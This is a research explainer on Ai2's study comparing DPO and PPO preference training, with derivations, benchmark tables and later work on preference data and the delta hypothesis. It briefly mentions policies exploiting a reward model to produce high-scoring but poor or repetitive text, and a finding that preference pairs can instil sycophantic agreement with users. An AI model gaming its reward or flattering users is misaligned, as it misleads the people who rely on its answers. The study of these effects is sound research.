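# "Unpacking DPO and PPO": Ai2's controlled study of learning from preference feedback

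## What the study compared, and how

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, in which developers adjust the model using judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. In 2024 two algorithms dominated this stage. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on a stored set of judgements. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which the model produces new responses during training and a second model, itself trained on the judgements, scores them. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the choice of algorithm matters compared with the choice of data, scoring model and prompts. PPO outscored DPO by 1.2 points out of 100 on the best data and by 0.7 on average across five datasets. Replacing a well-known human-labelled dataset with a good synthetic one made a larger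 difference, raising the score by 2.9 points.

The study grew out of a difference between the methods open developers used and those they heard industry used. Builders of open models, whose weights anyone can download, mostly used DPO. Nathan Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on the subject that when DPO came out in May 2023, many groups were struggling to get open versions of the older reinforcement learning pipeline to work. In *RLHF progress*, a 2023 post in his newsletter Interconnects, he wrote that DPO's loss function needed only four to six new lines of code. He had not yet heard of a commercial model trained with DPO, and expected a clear comparison with PPO within a year. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) also reports that ChatGPT and Claude relied on methods such as PPO, while DPO and its relatives often led the academic benchmarks.

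Lambert, who became a co-author of the Ivison study, explained its motive in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*. People had said off the record that PPO could beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average", without saying on which tests. The study was meant to find out whether an open group could get an advantage that large, or whether it was holding itself back by sticking with DPO.

Nine researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington wrote *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Nathan Lambert was at Ai2, Zeqiu Wu was at the university, and the other seven, Hamish Ivison, Yizhong Wang, Jiacheng Liu, Valentina Pyatkin, Noah A. Smith, Yejin Choi and Hannaneh Hajishirzi, belonged to both. They posted the paper on 13 June 2024, revised it on 7 October, and published it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that December.

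### From comparisons to a score

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes before preference training. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. This gets a model to respond helpfully, but someone has to write the good answers, and the model is never shown an example of what to avoid. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. A preference pair records one such judgement. It consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, with no numerical scores.

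PPO requires a numerical score for responses that nobody has compared. The score comes from a reward model, which is a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of a next word. Developers train it on pairs of responses using the Bradley–Terry model, which converts two scores into the probability that one response beats the other. The probability that response A beats response B is σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

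Suppose a reward model gives one response a score of 2 and another a score of 1. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the formula implies a 73% chance that a judge prefers the first response. Scores of 12 and 11 would imply the same 73%, because the formula uses only the gap between the scores. DPO depends on this property.

Training the reward model means lowering this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

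loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

Here R is the score. If the response that scored 2 is the chosen one, the loss is 0.31. If it is the rejected one, the loss is 1.31, and the training step moves the two scores towards the opposite order.

The next step is to train the language model itself, which this literature calls the policy, to earn high scores. Pursuing the score alone tends to go wrong. The reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it learned from, and a policy that strays far enough can end up with responses that score well and read badly, or with one high-scoring answer over and over. So the objective includes a charge for straying:

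maximize: average R(response) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's. For a single response, the penalty is β times the log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that response to the reference's. With an arbitrary β of 0.05, for example, a response with a score of 2 and a log-ratio of 10 has a penalty of 0.5, which leaves 1.5. In the Stanford lecture *Life after DPO*, Lambert (2024) explains the penalty as a way of not trusting the reward too much, since preferences are hard to model.

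PPO works towards this objective in a loop:

1. Take a batch of prompts. They need no labels and no stored answers.
2. Sample a response to each from the current policy.
3. Score the responses with the reward model and apply the KL penalty.
4. Update the policy to make the better-scoring responses more probable, and go back to the first step with the updated policy.

Developers use reinforcement learning because a response is a sequence of discrete word choices, and they can't differentiate the score back through those choices as they would with an ordinary loss.

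### Removing the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to avoid the loop. They started from the known result that the best possible policy for the objective above has an exact formula. The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by e^(R/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose the reference gives two responses 50% each and their scores are again 2 and 1. With β = 1, the best policy gives the first response 73%. With β = 0.5, the penalty for departing from the reference is smaller, and the best policy gives the first response 88%.

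The formula also runs backwards. If the best policy is the reference reweighted by reward, then the reweighting reveals the reward:

R(response) = β × log-ratio(response) + β × log Z

Z is the rescaling factor. It is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which makes it far too expensive to compute, and for a reward model used on its own that would be a serious obstacle. But Z depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between their scores, so Z cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

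loss = −log σ(β × log-ratio(chosen) − β × log-ratio(rejected))

This is the same loss as before, except that the policy replaces the reward model. Training is ordinary gradient descent on stored pairs, with no sampling and no separate reward model.

A worked example gives a feel for the sizes involved. At the start the policy and the reference are identical, both log-ratios are zero, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Now suppose training raises the log-ratio of the chosen response by 10 and lowers that of the rejected one by 10. With β set to 0.01 for the sake of the example, the quantity inside σ is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, and the loss drops to about 0.598. That isn't much of a drop for a policy that has become some 22,000 times likelier than the reference to produce that exact chosen response. (It is less wild than it sounds. Spread over a response of 200 tokens, the word fragments that models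 write in, it amounts to making each token about 5% more probable.)

DPO and PPO aim at the same optimum in theory, but they learn from different text. DPO uses only stored responses, which other models or people may have written, while PPO uses responses that the policy has just produced. Ivison and colleagues suggest that static data may limit exploration and so hurt DPO, but DPO is faster and simpler to run. The derivation doesn't show which of these matters more, so finding out required training models with both methods.

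### The experiment

"Unpacking DPO and PPO" varied four ingredients in turn: the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the policy training prompts, which are the unlabelled prompts that start each turn of PPO's loop. Only PPO requires a choice of the last two. The study first compared 14 preference datasets under DPO, then compared DPO with PPO on identical pairs from five of those datasets. It then kept PPO and changed the reward model, and finally the prompts. Because it did not test every combination, most of the 14 datasets have a DPO result but no PPO result.

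The main runs started from Tülu 2 13B, Ai2's fine-tuned version of Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) had built it by supervised fine-tuning on 326,154 examples, some from people and some from models such as GPT-4. Both the weights and the data were public, which makes the work easier to check. The model is weak by present standards, so the differences in score between runs are more interesting than the scores themselves.

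The authors tested each trained model on 11 benchmarks in six categories:

| Category | Benchmarks | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | MMLU | Knowledge of academic and professional subjects, by multiple choice |
| Reasoning | GSM8K, Big Bench Hard | Grade-school mathematics word problems; a collection of difficult reasoning tasks |
| Coding | HumanEval+, MBPP+ | Short programming problems, with tests that run the model's code |
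| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Whether answers avoid common misconceptions |
| Safety | ToxiGen, XSTest | Avoiding toxic text; refusing unsafe requests without refusing harmless ones that look similar |
| Instruction following | AlpacaEval 1 and 2, IFEval | How often a model acting as judge prefers the response to a reference answer; obedience to instructions that a program can check |

The headline figure, the overall average, is the mean of the six category scores, so a category with one benchmark counts as much as a category with three. A six-point gain in one category raises the average by one point.

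The choice of tests in such a suite can determine whether preference training looks worthwhile. In the 2023 paper, DPO on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset with ratings by GPT-4, raised the 13B model's AlpacaEval score by 10.6 points but its average by only 0.1, largely because its score on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, fell by 13.5 points. The 2024 suite has no multilingual test and includes more instruction following, and DPO with UltraFeedback raises the average there by 4.2 points. Lambert's complaint that nobody named the evaluation behind the industry rumours is relevant here, since the measured gain differs so much between the two suites.

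Along with the paper, the Allen Institute for AI released the Tülu 2.5 suite, which contains the trained policies, reward models, datasets and prompt sets. The training and evaluation code is also public.

The main result is a series of overall averages, each for a differently trained version of the same 13B model:

| Training | Overall average | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 56.8 | |
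| DPO on HH-RLHF | 58.1 | +1.3 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO on UltraFeedback, 13B reward model | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| PPO on UltraFeedback, 70B reward model | 62.8 | +0.6 |
| The same, with mathematics and code prompts mixed in | 62.4 | −0.4 |

HH-RLHF is a set of human comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. Its average of 58.1 comes from all 158,530 pairs. When Ai2 cut the set to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, the average was 57.8. UltraFeedback scored higher with well under half as much data as the full HH-RLHF set.

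Preference training raised the overall score by 6.0 points from the SFT model to the best PPO model. Truthfulness rose by 15.7 points, instruction following by 11.6, reasoning by 6.1 and coding by 2.2, while factuality and safety hardly changed. TruthfulQA, the only truthfulness benchmark, accounts for 2.6 of the 6.0 points.

The results in the lower half of the table somewhat disappointed the group. In a Stanford lecture shortly before publication, Lambert compared the group's expectations with its results, using preliminary figures. The group had expected a larger reward model to improve all scores, but reasoning improved while other scores declined. It had also expected extra prompts to help both generally and on its target tasks, but Lambert described the outcome as "Messy". Another slide reads "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why".

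Ivison and colleagues concluded from these runs that the quality of the preference data matters most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model, and the policy training prompts. They recommend training with PPO and a large reward model on a strong synthetic preference dataset, which in their tests was UltraFeedback. A developer who cares about one domain should add prompts from that domain. One who is short of computing power can use a 13B reward model instead of the 70B one, with a loss of 0.6 points.

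## Choosing the preference data

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* first compares 14 preference datasets by training Tülu 2 13B with DPO on each one separately, so that only the data changes. The datasets come from 13 sources, because UltraFeedback appears twice with different scoring. In the human datasets, people judged the responses. In the web datasets, votes on forum posts stand in for judgements. In the synthetic datasets, language models wrote or judged the responses, and often did both.

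| Dataset | Origin | Pairs | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, per-aspect scores | Synthetic | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall scores | Synthetic | 60,908 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Web | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| Orca Pairs | Synthetic | 12,859 | 57.2 |
| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 57.2 |
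| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | Synthetic | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| SHP-2 | Web | 500,000 | 56.9 |
| PRM800k | Human | 6,949 | 56.9 |
| SFT model, no preference training | | | 56.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | Human | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | 20,465 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human | 34,269 | 51.5 |

Nine of the 14 datasets left the model's average score within 1.3 points of the SFT model's. UltraFeedback with per-aspect scores raised the average by 4.2 points, and about 3.6 of those came from truthfulness, which rose from 56.6 to 69.3, and instruction following, which rose from 44.2 to 52.8. On factual knowledge, all 14 models scored between 54.7 and 55.7, close to the SFT model's 55.4. "Unpacking DPO and PPO" concludes that existing preference data is good for improving chat abilities and style, but much less good for teaching a model new facts.

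Chatbot Arena is a website where volunteers compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Training on its votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 data and to 58.1 with the 2024 data. The authors guess that the volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers, but they didn't test this. A milder possibility is that the volunteers simply dislike refusals, since the safety score also rewards correct refusals. These datasets rank at the bottom of the table mainly because of their safety scores. Across the other five categories, training on the 2023 votes, only 20,465 pairs, gives an average of 52.2, above HH-RLHF (51.1) and close to Nectar (52.5).

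### Scoring, origin and size

The datasets differ in many ways at once, so readers usually can't tell from the table why one beat another. The two versions of UltraFeedback are the exception, because they draw on the same responses and differ in the GPT-4 scores used to choose the preference pairs. GPT-4 gave each response an overall score and separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Choosing the pairs by the average of the separate ratings gave 61.0, and choosing them by the overall score gave 60.3.

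The comparison is well controlled, but the difference is small and the scores have no error bars. Later runs at Ai2 give a rough idea of the noise. When Ai2 repeated the supervised fine-tuning of an 8B model with five random seeds, the average scores ranged from 59.8 to 60.1. With three seeds at 70B, they ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. The difference of 0.7 at 13B is probably real, but it can't support a strong conclusion.

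"Unpacking DPO and PPO" also cites HelpSteer as evidence for per-aspect annotation. People rated each HelpSteer response on several qualities, and its 9,270 pairs worked as well as HH-RLHF's 158,530. But the two datasets also have different prompts, responses and annotators, and any of these could explain the result.

The finding that synthetic data beats human data depends mainly on the results for UltraFeedback and Nectar. The other three synthetic sets all score below both HH-RLHF and HelpSteer. Their small size may be the reason, although HelpSteer is smaller than two of them. AlpacaFarm comes closest to a direct test, since the same project collected labels from both people and GPT-4. The GPT-4 labels scored 56.9 and the human labels 56.2, but there were twice as many GPT-4 labels.

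The group cut Nectar and StackExchange to UltraFeedback's size, as it did HH-RLHF, which allows a comparison at equal size. UltraFeedback still leads all three, with Nectar at 58.4 and StackExchange at 56.7. Truthfulness scores fell for two of the smaller datasets. StackExchange dropped from 67.4 with 500,000 pairs to 56.2, slightly below the SFT model, and HH-RLHF dropped from 65.6 to 60.0, while Nectar barely changed. StackExchange's whole gain in truthfulness therefore depended on volume. It is unclear whether the extra variety or the extra training produced that gain, because three passes over a larger dataset also mean more training steps.

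### Overlap between the data and the tests

GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and also judges AlpacaEval, which supplies two of the three instruction-following benchmarks. A model that learns GPT-4's preferences will do well on those two even if it hasn't become more useful. In an appendix on PPO, the authors acknowledge that the labeller and judge are the same model. When they weakened the KL penalty, the model more closely followed a reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences, and its AlpacaEval 2 scores rose while its mathematics scores dropped.

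The overlap may inflate UltraFeedback's scores, but it doesn't explain why UltraFeedback ranks first. A crude check is to drop instruction following and average the other five categories. UltraFeedback then leads HH-RLHF by 2.1 points instead of 2.9, and Nectar by 1.1 instead of 1.8.

TruthfulQA is a separate concern because it contributes half of UltraFeedback's 4.2-point gain, and the original UltraFeedback includes prompts taken from it. According to a footnote, the study used a version without those prompts, but an appendix reports a model trained on 811 of them.

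The explanation is probably that the group drew the prompt subsets in that appendix from the fuller original dataset, since they add up to 63,966, about 3,000 more than the main dataset holds. Training on the 811 prompts alone gave a TruthfulQA score of 55.7, a little below the SFT model, though 811 pairs is very little training data. The large gains from the full HH-RLHF and StackExchange datasets also suggest that a model can improve on this benchmark without seeing its questions.

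### Labels or responses

UltraFeedback's responses come from 17 models of very different ability, so "Unpacking DPO and PPO" could use them to test whether good responses or good labels made the dataset effective. The researchers sorted the models by mean GPT-4 rating into strong, middle and weak groups. The strong group had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, WizardLM-70B and Bard, and the weak group had models such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. For each group, they built 10,000 pairs using only that group's responses, with the highest-rated response as chosen and a random lower-rated one as rejected.

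Training on the strong group's responses gave an overall average of 57.3, the middle group's 58.1 and the weak group's 57.5. "Unpacking DPO and PPO" infers that GPT-4's preferences between responses matter more than the strength of the models that wrote them.

The first half of that inference is better supported than the second. Response strength made little difference here, but GPT-4 labelled all three groups, so the test didn't vary the source of the labels, and their importance is inferred by elimination. There was also little room for the groups to differ, since with 10,000 pairs the best group gained 1.3 points over the SFT model, compared with 4.2 for the full dataset. The groups probably also differ in the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. The four strong models have mean ratings between 4.12 and 4.50, so a chosen response from this group is often only slightly better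 than the rejected one. The weak group's ratings cover a wider range.

The choice of prompts mattered more than response strength. When Ai2 trained on one prompt source at a time, average scores ranged from 56.7 with 811 TruthfulQA prompts to 58.9 with 20,939 prompts from Flan V2, a collection of instruction tasks. The different sizes of the subsets explain part of that range. Prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, gave the best instruction following of any single source (50.3) but the worst safety (87.5). For this reason, Ai2 recommends a varied set of prompts.

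### Larger and better-filtered sets

Ai2 soon produced better preference data than UltraFeedback, which had been the best open dataset. For Tülu 3, released in November 2024, Ai2's developers rebuilt the UltraFeedback pipeline with newer models. They sampled responses to each prompt from four models and had GPT-4o rate every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. They then averaged each response's ratings and paired the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. The resulting mix for the 8B model had 271,409 pairs and beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points, while the 70B model's mix had 334,302 pairs and beat it by 3.3.

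The developers suspect that the 70B model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's responses come from weaker models. If they are right, response quality starts to matter when the model being trained is strong, and a test on a 13B model from 2023 would not have shown this. The new mixes are also more than four times as large, so size may be part of the reason.

Their smaller experiments separate some of these factors:

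- More unique prompts raised scores. Reusing UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts with extra combinations of responses, up to 383,000 pairs, did not.
- On-policy data helped. Mixes that included responses from the SFT model itself did better than mixes written entirely by other models.
- The choice of judge had little effect. Five judges labelled the same 10,000 prompts, and the resulting models averaged between 56.6 (Llama 3.1 70B as judge) and 57.3 (GPT-4o).
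- Regenerated data beat the original. The developers kept the prompts of existing datasets, including the human-rated HelpSteer2, and replaced the responses and labels with synthetic ones.

The last of these is a stronger argument for synthetic data than the 14-way comparison was, because the prompts stayed the same.

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a later study by an outside group, compared five public preference datasets, including Tülu 3's. The group ran DPO with fixed settings on each dataset and tested the resulting models on 14 benchmarks. They trained two main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both already fine-tuned on Tülu's SFT data.

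| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| ORPO mixture | 52.09 | 58.52 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 57.02 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 58.11 |

UltraFeedback beats HelpSteer on both models, as it did in 2024, but it has dropped to third. Dataset size varies here too, so the table ranks the datasets as published and is weak evidence of the value of each pair.

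Djuhera and colleagues also scored every pair with an independent reward model. Its scores matched the stated preference only 70–80% of the time in the four general-purpose datasets. Reward models also make mistakes, so not all of the remaining pairs are mislabelled. Filtering on these scores and on ratings of prompt quality produced UltraMix, a mixture that is 30% smaller than Tülu 3's data and outperformed it on key benchmarks.

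A developer can also select pairs before paying for labels. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, assume that responses are cheap to generate and human judgements are expensive. They prove that, with n labelled pairs, the trained policy falls short of the best possible one by an amount proportional to

trace(I × Σ⁻¹) / n

I measures how strongly each direction in the model's parameters affects its behaviour, and Σ measures how much information the selected comparisons provide about that direction. A good selection therefore adds labels where the policy is sensitive and the existing comparisons provide little information. With a 2.8B model, training on half of HH-RLHF's pairs selected this way gave a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4.1, than training on an arbitrary half. The experiments are small, and the theory relies on assumptions that large networks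 satisfy only approximately.

### The gap between the two responses

A year later, Ivison co-authored *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng et al., 2025), which proposed that the difference in quality between the two responses, called the delta, drives preference training. If so, a model could improve by learning from pairs in which both responses are worse than its own.

A toy experiment shows the effect. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. When the researchers reversed the preference, the number fell to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, DPO hardly changed the number. The model had learned the direction of the difference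 between the paired responses and gone far beyond either one.

The effect was similar but milder for general quality. The researchers filtered UltraFeedback to keep only responses from models weaker than Llama-3.2-3B. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on the chosen responses lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

They also give a simplified mathematical model. Treat the ideal model, the student and two teachers as directions in space, and measure quality by the cosine of the angle to the ideal. Suppose the student scores 0.8, the better teacher 0.5 and the worse one 0.3. Imitating either teacher would make the student worse. Preference training instead moves the student along the difference between the teachers, which has a positive component of 0.2 in the ideal direction. The student can improve if

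(0.5 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.8²) > 0.8 × N

where N is the overlap between the student's errors and the errors in the teachers' difference. The left side is 0.072, so N has to be below 0.09. In a space with very many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, and N is usually close to zero.

Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts and its 8B SFT model, which averaged 57.2, but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, without using a judge. Training on these pairs raised the average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for Tülu 3's original preference data. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, the gain grew with the gap in GPT-4o's ratings until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off.

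Chosen responses helped less when they came from a model much weaker than the student, and training the student to prefer a 72B model's responses over those of a 32B or 14B model made it worse. The second result suggests another explanation for the UltraFeedback subset test, in which the strong models' responses did slightly worst. The gap between the chosen and rejected responses in their pairs may have been too small.

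The 2025 experiments also directly tested the effect of changing labels. GPT-4o's choices matched the rule "prefer the larger model" on 80.5% of pairs, so relabelling the data with them reversed about one pair in five. This lowered the score from 63.4 to 62.9. Individual labels seem to matter less than the 2024 paper inferred, as long as the chosen response is better on average.

Ai2 adopted the method for its next models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes 200,000 pairs for a reasoning model, each with a preferred response from Qwen3 32B and a rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. UltraFeedback supplied 32,778 of the prompts, but its responses and labels were not used. Ai2 chose this approach partly because few open reasoning models were available to fill a varied pool. Further supervised fine-tuning on the Qwen3 32B responses made the model worse, but DPO on the pairs raised the 32B Olmo model's score from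 66.2 to 70.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 75.8 to 81.9 on the programming test LiveCodeBench. Its IFEval score fell from 83.9 to 80.6. For the non-reasoning version, the team added judge-labelled pairs and found that the two kinds of data complemented each other.

It is less clear what the gap consists of. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) tested the role of correctness in mathematics by running DPO on all four combinations of right and wrong answers for the chosen and rejected responses. Every combination raised the model's score, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, including the one that preferred wrong answers to right ones, so much of the signal must come from something other than correctness. Some of what the model learns may be unwanted. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that pairs of this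 kind can give a model a tendency to agree with the user, even when their content is neutral.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, identify a more general weakness. If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any habit that distinguishes the two models predicts the label. For a habit that appears in a share p of the chosen responses and a share q of the rejected ones, the accuracy of guessing from the habit alone is

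½ + ½ × |p − q|

If the larger model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the smaller one 30%, bullet points alone are enough to identify the preferred response 75% of the time. More data doesn't help, because the new pairs contain the same clue. In the Qwen3 pairs, the chosen response was longer about 82% of the time, compared with 55% in a dataset built with many models and a judge.

In their tests, the many-model dataset raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's scores by 4.80 points on average, while data from single pairs of models lowered them by 0.14. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that data from Qwen 2.5 pairs matched Tülu 3's. The single pairs here came from Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, so the method may work for some pairs of models and fail for others.

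Curci and colleagues then drew responses from nine models, still without a judge. Average gains rose for three of the four models they trained, for example from 0.82 to 2.00 points for Gemma2-2B, but stayed well below those from judged data. UltraFeedback used both a judge and responses from 17 models. The 2024 study attributed UltraFeedback's performance to the judge's labels, but the variety of models may also have contributed.

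## Choosing between DPO and PPO

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher than DPO but took about nine times as long to train. When Ai2 tried both on a newer model later in 2024, PPO's lead had nearly disappeared. Experiments since then suggest that PPO benefits mainly from using responses the model generates during training, and that DPO can use them too.

### From one score to a signal for every token

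The reward model gives one score to a whole response, but the policy writes the response token by token, so PPO has to work out which tokens deserve the credit. It starts by giving every token a reward of its own. Each token pays its share of the KL penalty, and the last one also receives the score:

reward of a token = −β × log-ratio(token), plus the score if the token is the last

PPO also trains a value model, a network that reads an unfinished response and predicts the total reward still to come. The gap between the actual total and the prediction is the token's advantage:

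advantage = total reward from this token onwards − value model's prediction just before it

Suppose a three-token response earns a score of 2 and β is 0.05, the study's usual setting. The log-ratios and predictions below are invented.

| Token | Log-ratio | Reward | Total from here on | Predicted total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.02 | 1.94 | 1.50 | +0.44 |
| 2 | −0.2 | +0.01 | 1.96 | 1.90 | +0.06 |
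| 3 | 1.0 | +1.95 | 1.95 | 2.20 | −0.25 |

Training makes the first token more probable, because the outcome was better than the value model predicted, and makes the third less probable, even though the response as a whole scored well. In practice, the researchers used a smoothed version of the advantage that mixes the observed rewards with the value model's later predictions. The value model learns alongside the policy by reducing the squared error of its predictions.

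The last piece is a limit on how far one batch of responses can move the policy. PPO computes, for each token,

ratio = probability under the current policy ÷ probability under the policy that wrote the response

and maximizes the smaller of two quantities: the ratio times the advantage, and the same product with the ratio clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once the first token above has become 20% more probable than when the policy sampled it, making it more probable still earns nothing.

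*Unpacking DPO and PPO* prints this ratio with the reference model in the denominator. This is probably a slip, since clipping against the frozen SFT model would keep the policy from learning much. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) prints the standard form. The apparent error makes little difference to the main runs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, which updated the policy only once per batch. The policy being updated was the one that had just generated the responses, so the ratio was exactly 1 and clipping had no effect.

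### Settings and costs

PPO has many more settings than DPO, and some of them decide whether training works at all. These are the ones the researchers single out:

- They started the value model from the reward model. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, later compared this with starting from the policy and got better mathematics scores with the reward model.
- They gave a reward of −10 to any response that hit the length limit of 1,024 tokens before finishing.
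- They went through the prompts once. Further passes didn't help, and sometimes training collapsed.
- They updated the policy once on each batch of 64 responses. Repeated updates on the same batch made training unstable.

Generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time, so the researchers tried generating 512 at once. This cut a run from 60 hours to 12, but the policy had already changed by the time it trained on the later responses in a batch. Training was unstable until the researchers recomputed the probabilities and value predictions with the current models before each update. Even then, the score was 61.1 instead of 61.7. Using batches of 256 prompts with four responses each raised it to 61.4 and took 32 hours. These are small differences between single runs, but they are consistent with the later evidence on fresh responses.

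The group tried three values of β and three learning rates for DPO, and settled on a β of 0.01, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and three passes through the data. DPO training on UltraFeedback took 9 hours. PPO took 3 days, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model.

### The comparison on five datasets

For each dataset, the study trained DPO and PPO's reward model on the same preference pairs, and took PPO's prompts from those pairs. The StackExchange, HH-RLHF and Nectar rows use versions of those datasets cut to UltraFeedback's size. The category columns below give PPO's score minus DPO's.

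| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
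| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 |
| Average | | | +0.7 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 |

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* concludes from the bottom row that PPO helps most with reasoning, coding and safety. Only the coding result holds up across the datasets. The safety figure is

(0.6 + 12.1 − 0.6 − 0.7 − 0.1) ÷ 5 = 2.3

and without Chatbot Arena it becomes −0.2. Even on Chatbot Arena, PPO did not make the model safer than it had been before preference training. Its safety score fell from 91.8 to 79.4, against 67.3 with DPO. In the other five categories PPO was behind DPO on that dataset, by 0.9 points on average.

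Leaving out Nectar also reduces PPO's lead in reasoning from 1.3 to 0.3 and its deficit in truthfulness from 2.5 to 1.1. On UltraFeedback, the dataset a developer would choose, PPO was ahead in truthfulness.

PPO scored higher than DPO in coding on all five datasets. Its scores were between 45.6 and 47.7, all slightly above the SFT model's 45.1. DPO scored below the SFT model on three datasets, with a low of 39.0 on Nectar. So most of PPO's lead comes from DPO making the model worse at coding.

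PPO and DPO scored about the same on instruction following overall, even though PPO beat DPO by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and tended to do better on AlpacaEval 1. For the overall scores to match, PPO must have scored roughly 3 points lower than DPO on IFEval.

The researchers also noticed that PPO models were much more likely to write out their reasoning step by step on mathematics problems, and they suggest this explains the gain in reasoning. It may be part of the explanation, but the study's reasoning tests already show the model worked examples with the steps written out, which should help a DPO model write out its steps too.

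### How much weight 0.7 points can bear

"Unpacking DPO and PPO" reports that PPO's average improvement is significant, with p below 0.05 in a paired t-test, but does not say which scores were paired. Pairing the overall averages for the five datasets gives a mean difference of 0.68 with a standard error of 0.23 (t ≈ 3.0, p ≈ 0.04), so this is probably the test that was run. Pairing the 30 category scores instead gives t ≈ 1.1 and p ≈ 0.28. Calling the improvement significant therefore depends on pairing the overall averages, and on treating five datasets, all tested on one starting model, as a fair sample of datasets in general.

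Each result also seems to rest on a single run. The main results list PPO on UltraFeedback at 62.2, but the appendix on training speed lists 61.7 for what it describes as the same setup, without explaining the difference. The lower figure would reduce PPO's lead on UltraFeedback from 1.2 points to 0.7. A half-point discrepancy is large relative to PPO's overall lead of 0.7. However, PPO came out ahead in all five comparisons. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would win all five by chance about one time in 16.

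In a repeat on Llama 3 8B, DPO scored 64.1 and PPO, with a reward model of the same size, scored 64.9. (The paper's text describes this trend as "DPO performing better than PPO", but its table shows the reverse.) PPO still led overall, but the lead came from a different category. Coding contributed almost nothing this time, while PPO's 5.6-point gain in instruction following accounts for more than the entire lead. A gain in that category is the hardest to interpret because GPT-4 was both labeller and judge.

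PPO's lead over DPO was the joint largest on UltraFeedback, the best data in the study, and the two methods nearly tied on HH-RLHF. Some later accounts get this wrong, including *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference training that cites the study as showing that DPO can match PPO when the data is good.

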